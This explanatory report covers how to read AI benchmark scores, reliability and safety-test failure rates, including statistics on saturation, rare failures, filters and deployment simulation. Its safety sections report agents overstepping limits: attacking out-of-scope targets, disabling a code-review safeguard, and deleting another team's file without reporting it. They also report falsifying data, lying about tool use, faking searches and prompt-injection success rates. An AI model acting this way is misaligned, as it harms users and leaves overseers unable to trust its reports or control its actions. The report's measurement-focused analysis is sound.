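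A benchmark's slope determines how much it can contribute. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty. To raise its expected score from 20% to 80%, a model must gain about 35 ECI points on WeirdML, which has a shallow slope, but about 13 on ARC-AGI, which has a steep one. ARC-AGI therefore separates models sharply near its level of difficulty, but models far above that level all score close to 100%, and models far below it all score close to 0%.

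Scores on Epoch AI's index are meaningful only relative to other scores, because Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a 7-point lead equals about half a year of progress at that pace. Small leads are less certain. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the lead in March 2025 with a score of 144.6, but its 90% interval ran from 142.6 to 147.3 and overlapped slightly with the interval for o1, an earlier model that scored 142.7.

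Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number can fully describe what a model can do. Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified than their general capability predicted and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), which reconstructs the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), found four separate abilities behind the single score, including scientific knowledge and the ability to act as an agent. Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that a highly specialised model can get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field.

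The index also inherits the faults of its benchmarks, including wrong answer keys and test conditions unlike real use, and it leaves out speed and price. It also weights benchmarks implicitly. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence. A subject with many benchmarks can therefore count for more than one with few, and they say their collection probably leans towards maths and reasoning.

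Epoch AI now publishes separate versions of the ECI for maths, software and cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that a model with a general ECI of 155 and a maths ECI of 160 does as well at maths as a typical model with a general ECI of 160. These scores help a buyer find models with unusual strengths. They can't show whether AI is improving faster at maths than at software, because the method scales every version to the same level as the general index.

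The two indices suit different questions. Artificial Analysis runs the same tests on every model under standard conditions, so a buyer can apply its own weights to the separate results. Epoch AI combines its own tests with outside scores, often from different harnesses, which makes close comparisons less reliable. But combining these scores also allows its index to track progress over several years, as new benchmarks replace outdated ones.

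### What a "hallucination rate" counts

Even a single measure can mislead if readers go by its name. AA-Omniscience asks factual questions and allows a model to decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" sounds like the share of answers that are false. In fact the calculation leaves out every question that the model got right. The rate is the share of the remaining questions on which it gave a wrong answer when it could have declined. To get wrong answers as a share of all questions, a reader has to use the accuracy as well:

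$$\text{wrong answers} = \text{hallucination rate} \times (1 - \text{accuracy})$$

The accuracy and hallucination rates below are from November 2025, as reported in The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. We calculated the last two columns from these rates, ignoring partly correct answers.

| Model | Accuracy | "Hallucination rate" | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of questions answered |
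|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53% | 88% | 41% | 44% |
| GPT-5.1 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 56% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 50% |

Gemini 3 Pro had a higher hallucination rate than GPT-5.1 and Grok 4, but it gave fewer wrong answers than GPT-5.1 because it answered more questions correctly. Grok 4 answered as many questions correctly as GPT-5.1 and declined to answer more often.

Which column matters depends on the use. A lawyer who reads the answers wants to know how many are wrong, which is shown in the last column, where Gemini 3 Pro did best. A company that wants its model to pass questions it can't answer to a human expert should look at the hallucination rate, where Grok 4 did best.

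People who ask a model ordinary questions will probably see a much smaller share of wrong answers than these percentages. This is because Artificial Analysis, when it revised the test, removed questions that had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between models.

### Reliability across repeats

Two agents can have the same 90% average success rate but fail in different ways. The first might always succeed at the same 90 of 100 tasks and always fail the other ten, while the second has a 90% chance of succeeding at each task. A company can find out which ten tasks the first agent fails and give them to people. The second could fail any task, so none is safe to leave unchecked. If a job consists of eight such tasks and the results are independent, the second agent completes all eight only 43% of the time (0.9⁸). To complete 90% of such jobs, it would have to succeed at each task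 about 98.7% of the time.

Running every task twice is enough to distinguish the steady agent from the erratic one. The steady agent always gets the same result both times, while the erratic one does so 82% of the time. Real agents are often a mixture of the two, like the coding agent in AgentLens, whose results varied on half of its scenarios.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) summarises a larger study of this problem. The researchers tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five runs of each task. They also reworded instructions without changing their meaning, altered data formats, simulated technical faults and asked the agents how confident they were.

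The agents often coped well with faults such as a service timing out, but a harmless change of wording could make them fail. Most could not predict which tasks they would get wrong, so a company could not rely on them to ask for help at the right moment. Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily, but a combined measure of consistency, robustness and predictability improved only slightly.

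The researchers call these findings preliminary, and they used few benchmarks. The study also predates every 2026 model, so it can't show how reliable current agents are. But its comparison across models gives buyers a reason to ask for reliability results separately, since a newer, more accurate model may be no more consistent than the one it replaces.

Faulty answer keys can badly distort such results. An agent that is confident and right looks overconfident if the key is wrong. When the researchers removed items with known grading errors from τ-bench, a customer service benchmark, almost all the agents' predictability scores improved.

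How much reliability a buyer needs depends on whether someone checks the work. Researchers at Princeton University suggest that 90% accuracy may be fine for an assistant whose user reviews each result but inadequate for an agent that works alone. The severity of failures also matters, but an average weights them all equally.

### Benchmarks near their ceiling

A ranking always has a first place, even when the test can no longer separate the best models. Researchers call such a benchmark saturated. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured saturation in 60 text benchmarks by comparing the gap between the first and fifth model with the uncertainty in that gap:

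$$S = e^{-R^2}, \qquad R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{SE \text{ of the difference}}$$

An $S$ near 1 means the top five are too close to separate. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation ($S$ of 0.7 or more).

The number 29 depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculated the standard error. They treated each benchmark as if it had only the square root of its real number of items, so that a few huge benchmarks would not dominate the results. For a 1,000-item test on which the top five models score between 91% and 93%, this method would count about 32 items and give an $S$ of 0.92, which is very high saturation. Counting all 1,000 items would give an $S$ of about 0.07, which is low. When they used the full item counts, only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same one of five saturation bands, although the order from most to least saturated hardly changed. The study is therefore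 better evidence about which benchmarks are more saturated than about how many are saturated.

Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated, and larger ones less so. The size effect comes partly from the formula, because more items mean a smaller standard error. Akhtar and colleagues also found no sign that keeping test items private reduces saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to rule out a real benefit. Artificial Analysis, by contrast, doubled the weight on tests with private questions or answers to 40% in September 2026 to make gaming harder, and then raised it to 45%. The finding and the weighting are compatible, since privacy can prevent leaks without stopping good models from reaching the ceiling.

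Test makers often respond to saturation by removing easy items. CritPt's "hard subset" keeps 40 of the original 70 physics problems, leaving out the 30 that seven leading models solved in all five attempts. If two models solve 50 and 54 of the 70 problems, including those 30, they score 71% and 77% on the full set but 50% and 60% on the hard subset. The gap in percentage points is nearly twice as wide, but it is still four problems, and the margin of error has grown in the same proportion.

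Saturation can be good news for a buyer. If five models all score about 95% on a valid test of the job they would do, the buyer can choose the cheapest. A tie on a small or flawed benchmark doesn't justify that choice. Akhtar and colleagues likewise distinguish a test that models have mastered from one too coarse to show their remaining weaknesses.

### Publishing only the best results

A developer can raise its published score without improving its model. Suppose it trains ten equally good variants, tests each on 500 items and publishes the highest score. If each variant's true score is 80%, the standard error is 1.8 points. The highest of ten independent results is on average 1.54 standard errors above the true value, so the published score will be about 2.8 points too high on average, even if the developer reports it accurately.

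If all ten variants answer the same items, their errors are not fully independent, and the gain from selection falls to about 2 points under Wang's rule of thumb. The gain would be even smaller for variants that give nearly identical answers.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) argued that Chatbot Arena, a public voting site, let developers test several private variants of a model and withhold the weaker scores. It reported that Meta tested 27 variants there before releasing Llama 4. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that any developer could test models before release. It also objected to the assumption that the variants are equally good, because if they differ, the one with the highest score is probably a better model as well as a luckier one. Retesting the chosen variant on new data would show how much of its advantage is real, since any part due to luck would disappear.

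Developers can also choose which benchmarks to report. If two equally good models take ten independent tests, there is about a 95% chance that a given model will lead on at least three of them. Its developer could then publish a table with three wins and no losses.

Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may report only flattering scores. To limit this bias in its index, it runs its own tests and collects results from independent leaderboards, which publish them whatever the outcome. A buyer can limit the same bias by choosing the benchmarks that matter to it before looking at any results, then asking each developer for its scores on all of them. If a score is missing, the buyer should find out why, though the gap doesn't prove that the result was bad.

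### When one number is enough

A composite index works well for making a shortlist. Ho and colleagues compared their composite capability scores with "time horizons", a separate measure based on how long people take to do the tasks a model can complete. The composite scores accounted for about 85% of the variation in the logarithm of time horizons, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks with enough data. A buyer comparing models' general ability is therefore usually better off with an index than with any one benchmark picked from a model announcement.

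A company choosing among 40 models can safely drop most of those that score far below the leaders on a general index, unless price matters more than ability. It should set the cut-off loosely, because a gap of a point or two may come from chance or from how the index is weighted. It should also add to its shortlist any specialised models that the index would underrate.

The index is much less useful for choosing among the models that remain. GLM-5.3-Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra both scored 42 in version 4.3 of the Intelligence Index, but GLM-5.3-Flash cost an average of $0.25 per task and Terra cost $1.40. Before paying more than five times as much for Terra, a company should run both models several times on a sample of its own work and check which tasks each one fails.

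## From a failure rate in testing to failures in use

A company that tests a model on a sample of its own work gets a failure rate, say 2 bad results in 1,000 tasks. To decide whether to accept that rate, it needs to estimate how many failures it will get in a month and how much damage they will do.

### Expected failures and their cost

Failure rates differ between kinds of use, so the estimate has to treat each kind separately. If $v_k$ is the number of uses of kind $k$ in a month, $r_k$ is the failure rate for that kind and $s_k$ is the average harm from one failure, then

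$$\text{expected failures} = \sum_k v_k r_k, \qquad \text{expected harm} = \sum_k v_k r_k s_k$$

Take an online shop with an AI customer service agent:

| Kind of use | Uses per month | Failure rate | Expected failures | Cost of each | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | 900,000 | 0.1% | 900 | $1 | $900 |
| Paying refunds | 90,000 | 0.5% | 450 | $50 | $22,500 |
| Changing account details | 10,000 | 1% | 100 | $1,000 | $100,000 |

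The overall failure rate is 0.145%, and most failures are wrong answers to questions. But account changes, which are 1% of uses, cause 81% of the cost.

Now suppose a new model halves all three failure rates, so the shop lets it handle five times as many account changes. Failures fall from 1,450 a month to 925, but the expected cost rises from about $123,000 to $262,000. Although the new model is safer in testing, the shop loses more money because it gave the model more account changes to handle.

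Each failure can also do more harm as a model becomes more capable. The Decoder reports AISI's warning that cheating by more capable models could have worse consequences even if they cheat no more often. Such models could find methods that are harder to detect and do more damage when they work.

An expected count is an average, so it is less helpful for very rare and severe failures. An expected 0.1 disasters a year means roughly a 10% chance of at least one that year. Failures can also come in clusters. If an update makes the agent misread the refund policy, it will do so for every customer on the same day.

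### What a test with no failures rules out

Testers often see no failures at all. The usual formula for a confidence interval then gives a width of zero, but there is a simple replacement. If the true failure rate is $r$ and the runs are independent, the chance of $n$ clean runs in a row is $(1-r)^n$. The highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

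$$(1-r)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; n\ln(1-r) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3 \;\Rightarrow\; r \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The last step works because $\ln(1-r)$ is close to $-r$ when $r$ is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. After 300 clean runs, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%. At that rate, a service with a million uses a day would have 10,000 failures a day. The true rate may be far lower, but 300 runs are too few to establish that.

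Testers need about three million runs without a failure to support a claim that the failure rate is below one in a million. At $3.26 per task, the average that Artificial Analysis measured for GPT-6 Astra on its index, those runs would cost almost $10 million. If one run fails, testers need about 4.7 million runs in total.

The rule also makes three assumptions that often fail:

- **The runs are independent.** If the 300 runs are five repeats of 60 scenarios, and the model always does the same thing in a given scenario, there are really only 60 results, and the limit is 5%.
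- **The grader catches every failure.** AISI treats the cheating rates from its own tests as lower bounds because the AI monitor that reads the transcripts may miss some cases. If a monitor catches 80% of failures, the limit after 300 apparently clean runs rises from 1% to 1.25%.
- **The tests resemble the use.** OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes simulated hacking exercises in which AISI changed one part of the instructions. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. The rate fell thirtyfold, so a limit calculated under one wording would tell a user nothing about the other.

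A test with no failures can still be informative if it has many runs. The same card reports a test by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, in which Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. When the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, Astra falsified none in 20,000 runs. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.015% for that rate, less than a tenth of the original 0.17%. The explanation therefore reduced falsification in this test, though Apollo cautions that Astra often suspected it was being tested.

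### Many attempts at the same target

People who want a harmful answer can keep asking. For independent attempts that each have a chance $p$ of success, pass@k, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts, is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI safety, ran a public contest with AISI in which participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 AI models to misbehave while acting as agents (Gray Swan, 2025). About 62,000 attempts (3.4%) succeeded. At that rate, 20 independent attempts would have about an even chance of at least one success.

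Real attempts are seldom independent, and an average can hide very different risks, as it did for the steady and erratic agents. If attacks succeed 1% of the time because each attempt has a 1% chance against any target, an attacker who tries each target 100 times will break into about 63% of them. If attacks succeed 1% of the time because one target in 100 always gives way and the others never do, the attacker will break into only 1%, however many times they try. The formula also ignores that people learn from their failures and share what works.

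For this reason, some testers now report the chance that at least one of several attacks will succeed. Gray Swan does this in its test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a web page. OpenAI's card puts the estimated chance over 15 attempts at 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports a later comparison, also over 15 attacks, in which the figures ranged from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If all attacks were equally likely to work, 94.3% would correspond to about 17% per attack. A reader might not realise that "resists 83% of attacks" in one report and "94% chance of compromise" in another could describe the same model.

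### Why most alarms about rare misuse are false

Developers use filters to catch misuse, and the quality of a filter depends on two rates. Sensitivity is the share of bad requests that it flags, and specificity is the share of harmless requests that it lets through. A filter with 99% for both sounds excellent. But suppose that only one request in 10,000 is bad. Out of a million requests:

| | Bad requests | Harmless requests |
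|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 999,900 |
| Flagged | 99 | 9,999 |
| Let through | 1 | 989,901 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms, about 1%, are correct. If the filter blocks requests automatically, it turns away about 100 legitimate users for each misuser. If people review the alarms, they have to read more than 10,000 requests to find the 99 from misusers.

In a test where half of the requests are bad, 99% of the same filter's alarms would be correct. Developers often test filters on such mixtures, so decision-makers should ask for sensitivity and specificity separately and do this calculation with the share of bad requests they expect. If one request in 10,000 is bad, the specificity would have to be about 99.99% for half the alarms to be correct. Sending the alarms to a second filter of the same quality would also bring the share of correct alarms close to half, but only if the two filters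 make unrelated mistakes.

Grader errors also affect the measurement of rare failures. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 of every 100,000 replies, and the AI grader wrongly flags 0.1% of good replies. The grader will flag about 110 replies per 100,000, eleven times the true rate. OpenAI's monitor for coding agents has a top severity level for actions that belong to a broader misaligned plan. Every alarm at that level has been false, apart from those for artificial cases that OpenAI made to check the monitor. Someone has to read the flagged cases before the count can be used as a failure rate.

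### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

A developer can't run three million tests for every behaviour it worries about, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate rare failures from fewer runs. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses the fact that a prompt can have a small chance of causing a failure even if it doesn't cause one when tested. A model might refuse a request 999 times out of 1,000. A single run would almost certainly show a refusal, although the request has a 0.1% chance of getting through.

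Their method has four steps:

1. **Collect prompts.** Testers take a sample, typically 100 to 1,000, of the kind of prompt that the model will face in use.
2. **Measure the chance of failure for each prompt.** They can sample many replies and count the bad ones. A cheaper way is to calculate the probability that the model assigns to one particular harmful reply.
3. **Fit a line to the ten worst prompts.** The statistical theory of extreme values suggests that the highest probabilities follow a regular pattern as the number of prompts grows.
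4. **Extend the line** to the number of prompts expected in use.

The pattern is a power law. If one prompt in $n$ has a failure probability above $p_n$, then

$$-\ln p_n = c\,n^{-a}$$

where $c$ and $a$ come from the fitted line. In practice, $-\ln p_n$ shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in prompts. Say one prompt in 100 has a failure probability above 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 0.1%. The value of $-\ln p_n$ has fallen from 9.2 to 6.9, a factor of 0.75. Applying this factor again gives 5.2, so one prompt in 10,000 should be above about 0.56%. Once more gives 3.9, so one in 100,000 should be above about 2%. A tester with 1,000 prompts would have seen nothing worse than about 0.1%.

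Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using an AI model to write 100,000 requests for each substance. They made forecasts from up to 1,000 of these requests and compared each forecast with the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 requests to 90,000.

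The average error across all the forecasts was equivalent to a factor of about 50. However, the method underestimated the risk only 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the prompts. Underestimates are the dangerous errors here because they could lead a developer to release a model that it should have fixed.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact reply, which is a poor substitute for the chance of getting any useful instructions. The researchers therefore ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling at least 100 replies to each request and checking them for a key term. In 75% of cases, the forecasts were right about whether the worst request would succeed in more than half of its attempts.

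The method has three main weaknesses. It relies on ten data points, so a lucky or unlucky sample of prompts can change the forecast a lot. It assumes that prompts in use come from the same source as those in the test, but real attackers change their approach when it fails. Finally, the researchers expect the pattern to continue at larger scales, but they never checked a forecast more than three orders of magnitude beyond the test, and going from 1,000 prompts to a billion is six. The models they tested are also now old.

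### Replaying past conversations

OpenAI's method, deployment simulation, starts from what people actually ask. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with an earlier model, remove identifying information, and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
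3. Use an automated auditor to search the replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Use AI graders to count the known kinds. The share of replies with each kind is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The examples below range from the best forecast to the worst, in cases per 100,000 replies:

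| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools would have been very useful to someone deciding on the release, because it predicted a threefold increase almost exactly. The forecast for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator and acts as if it had done a search, would have badly misled them, since it predicted a large fall but the rate tripled. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the releases, with the worst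 errors roughly ten times larger.

How much the simulation adds is unclear. When the rate of a behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's existing tests of difficult prompts. But compared with assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, the simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours and no better on average. It was closer for 8 of the 11 behaviours that changed a lot, but a decision-maker can't know in advance which ones those will be.

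The GPT-5.4 forecasts also weren't all made before release. The researchers registered a set on March 6, 2026, then improved the simulation after the model came out and registered new forecasts on April 20. They had not yet looked at the observed rates, so they could not have fitted the forecasts to them, but they did correct some baseline figures afterwards. Because the same AI graders produced both the forecasts and the observed rates, a close match does not prove that either is the true rate of misbehaviour.

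Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the real product. The researchers found this by having GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations, which removed any difference in what users asked. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the product, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging because engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict what users will do with a new model.

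Deployment simulation can't find failures that are too rare for the sample. OpenAI puts the limit at about one in 200,000 messages. A new kind of misbehaviour has to be more common than that to be discovered. With 700,000 conversations, the rule of three would give a limit of about one in 233,000, but that assumes the auditor spots a behaviour that occurs once. Williams and colleagues assumed that the behaviour would need to occur at least ten times, and they allowed for several new kinds at once, which gives a limit of about one in 35,000. A disaster that occurs once in ten million conversations would have only a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

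Old conversations also provide little evidence about new abilities. If a new model can run a company's accounts, few earlier users will have asked for that. Outside auditors also lack access to private conversations. When the researchers used WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. That is still accurate enough to show roughly which problems are common.

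Agents are harder to simulate because their actions change files and other systems. OpenAI's Codex simulation of GPT-6 Astra covered 54,218 staff tasks and used another AI model to imitate the tools' responses. When a judge model was given one real and one simulated record and had to pick the real one, it chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart.

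Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. In one case, a user asked for an emergency change, and Astra altered a safeguard that allowed only reviewed code into the live product. At these rates, a million tasks would produce about 630 serious flags with Astra and 1,350 with Sol. If staff gave Astra more than about 2.1 times as much of the same work as they had given Sol, the total number of serious flags would be higher than with Sol.

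Neither model received a flag at the top severity level. By the rule of three, the rate of such flags could still be as high as one in 18,000 tasks. OpenAI presents the results as evidence about use inside the company, where the tasks differ from those of its customers. The card does not include later rates from real use to compare with this forecast.

### What Gray Swan's cheating rates measure

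In December 2026 Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One test measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, the agent has to free up space in a shared file store. One agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

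The 20 models' scores ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 4.1%, Gemini 4 Neon 8.0% and Grok 4.7 50.9%. All the models faced the same scenarios, which Gray Swan keeps private so that developers can't train on them. The gap between the highest and lowest scores is far too wide to be due to chance. To average 62.8%, Gemini 3.8 Flash must have cheated at least once in 16 or more of the 25 scenarios, so its score doesn't depend on one or two odd tasks. An average of 0.8% could come from a single scenario in which the model cheated in 20% of runs, so a different choice of 25 scenarios could easily reorder the models with the lowest scores.

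None of these figures is the share of everyday tasks in which an agent will cheat. Gray Swan chose scenarios that offer a way to cheat, and many ordinary tasks don't. A company that gives an agent 10,000 tasks a day would need to know how many of them offer a similar opportunity:

| Share of tasks with an opportunity | Cheating per day at 0.8% | Cheating per day at 62.8% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8 | 63 |
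| 20% | 16 | 1,256 |

The second model is about 80 times worse in both rows, but the number of incidents depends just as much on the company's work. Even the ratio of 80 holds only if the opportunities resemble those in the test.

A model's failure rate on selected test cases can reveal little about how often it fails in use. Williams and colleagues list OpenAI's data on GPT-5.4's failure rates on difficult prompts and in real conversations. For sexual content, the rate on difficult prompts was about 60 times as high as in real conversations (6.7% against 0.11%). For violent content, it was more than 1,200 times as high (16.9% against 0.014%), so no single conversion factor would work for both. For help with non-violent crimes, the model had no failures on the difficult prompts but failed in about 11 of every 100,000 real replies.

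A low cheating rate on the tracker can still mean regular incidents in use. An agent that has 50 opportunities to cheat each day and takes 0.8% of them will cheat about once every two and a half days. At 4.1%, it will cheat about twice a day.

A company can estimate what share of its own tasks give an agent an opportunity to cheat. Staff could review a random sample of 500 recent tasks and mark those in which an agent could have faked the result, damaged someone else's work or exceeded its permissions. If they mark 25, the share is about 5%, with a margin of error of roughly 2 percentage points. The company could then run the agent on copies of those 25 tasks to see whether it cheats as often as it does in Gray Swan's scenarios, and how much damage each incident would do.

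## Whether high scores carry over to real work

A company that runs an agent on copies of its own tasks learns how often the agent's output is right. How much the agent helps the company's staff also depends on what they tell it, whether they notice its mistakes and how long they spend checking its work. Researchers have measured how much AI helps people in medicine and software, where people hope that high scores will carry over to real work, and in biology, where people fear that they will.

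### Diagnosis from case files

On October 22, 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which a language model plays several doctors who suggest diagnoses, order tests and challenge one another. The system starts with a short description of a patient and must request any other information. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier paper on the system, explains that a second language model, the "Gatekeeper", has the case file and answers these requests.

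The study used 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 325 cases of patients admitted through an emergency department. *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026) gives the results:

| | Journal cases | Emergency cases |
|---|---|---|
| MAI-DxO, running on GPT-5 | 83.2% | 80.3% |
| Generalist doctors | 36.1% | 46.8% |

The doctors could use reference materials. Without them, they got 22% of the journal cases right.

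The gap is far too large to be chance, but the comparison favoured MAI-DxO. Punto Informatico's *Microsoft sviluppa una Superintelligenza medica* points out that each doctor worked alone, and that a hospital would send such cases to specialists, none of whom took part. Most of MAI-DxO's accuracy came from the underlying model. GPT-5 with a short prompt got 78.9% of the journal cases right, about four points less than MAI-DxO, though MAI-DxO cut the estimated cost per case from $8,400 to about $5,400. MAI-DxO raised the newer GPT-5.5's accuracy on those cases from 72% to almost 87%, but on the emergency cases GPT-5.5 scored about 85% with or without it.

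The emergency cases are closer to what a hospital sees, but according to Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis*, they include only patients with an identifiable complaint and a final diagnosis. When a file does not contain the answer to a question, the Gatekeeper can make one up. Clinicians reviewed 71 of the cases and corrected the recorded diagnosis in 13 (18%). Many of the other recorded diagnoses may also be wrong, unless the reviewers chose those 71 cases because they looked doubtful.

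An earlier study avoided some of these problems by using real emergency records as they stood at the time. In April 2026, researchers from Harvard and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston reported that an OpenAI reasoning model had outperformed two experienced physicians given the same limited information. KIOS's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* (2026) describes how they compared the diagnoses at three points between triage and admission. So the model's skill at published case reports carried over to messier records. But medical staff had already examined the patients and written the records, and the model received only text. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, doubts that it would have done so well with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital.

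### When the public supplies the symptoms

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026), a randomised study led by the University of Oxford, tested what happens when members of the public use a model themselves. The study used ten medical scenarios, and its 1,298 participants had to identify the condition and choose a course of action, such as staying at home or calling an ambulance. Some had help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used a source of their own choice.

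| | Right condition | Right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The people with models did no better than the control group on either measure. The models alone had named the right condition almost every time, so a lack of medical knowledge can't explain most of the 60-point drop. The researchers attribute the drop to the interaction between people and models. They also found that neither medical benchmarks nor simulated patients predicted the failures. This is a reason for caution about MAI-DxO's results, because its Gatekeeper is also simulated and answers from a clinical file.

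The two studies also differ in whether a person had to use the answer. Microsoft's researchers compared the system's final diagnosis with the recorded one. In the Oxford study, a person had to pick out the right suggestion from a conversation and decide what to do about it. For a service that advises the public, choosing the right course of action matters more than naming the condition, and the models did so only 56.3% of the time even on their own.

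The three models in the Oxford study date from 2024, and much stronger ones have replaced them. Newer models may be better at asking for missing symptoms, so the 34.5% is not a good estimate for a current chatbot. However, only another test with people could show that they now do better with a chatbot's help. A higher score on medical questions would not show this, because the models in the study could already answer correctly on their own and people still did badly with them.

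Google and Beth Israel Deaconess tested AMIE, a medical chatbot, with real patients under close supervision and published the study in *The Lancet* in October 2026. Between April and November 2025, 98 patients described their symptoms to AMIE in writing and then saw a clinician. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* reports that the doctors monitoring the chats never had to stop one for safety, although they recorded one hallucination and gave clarifications in five cases. With no safety stops in 98 chats, the true rate of such stops could still be as high as about 3%, by the rule of three.

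AMIE's first suggestion matched the clinicians' final diagnosis in 56% of cases, and its first seven included that diagnosis in 90%, according to Libnanews' *AMIE*. A list of seven is useful to a clinician who can rule out six, but much less so to a worried patient at home. One caregiver thought that mentioning lymphoma as a possibility might have made a patient anxious. The study excluded emergencies, known pregnancies and psychiatric complaints, and did not measure whether patients' health improved.

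The hospital considering a model for triage can place itself among these studies:

| Study | Who supplied the information | Who used the answer |
|---|---|---|
| MAI-DxO | A language model with the case file | Nobody |
| Emergency records | Medical staff, in writing | Nobody |
| AMIE | Patients, in writing from home | Patients, and clinicians at the appointment |
| Oxford | Members of the public, from a scenario | The same people |

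If nurses enter the symptoms and make the final decision, the results on emergency records are the most relevant. If patients type their own symptoms into a screen in the waiting room, the hospital should worry more about the Oxford results. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO directly. That study should provide better evidence than either set of results.

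### Code that passes tests and code that people accept

SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI dropped because of leaked and faulty items, uses real software problems and counts a fix as correct if it passes automated tests. The maintainers who decide what goes into a project's code also care whether the fix is readable, follows the project's conventions and leaves other features working.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects review 296 AI-written fixes for 95 problems. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each fix. The fixes came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5.

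People can disagree about code quality, so METR also had the maintainers review 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its fixes accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%.

After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were still an average of 24 percentage points lower than the automated scores (standard error 2.7 points). METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the fixes that pass the tests. Maintainers rejected some fixes over style, but others broke something else or did not solve the problem.

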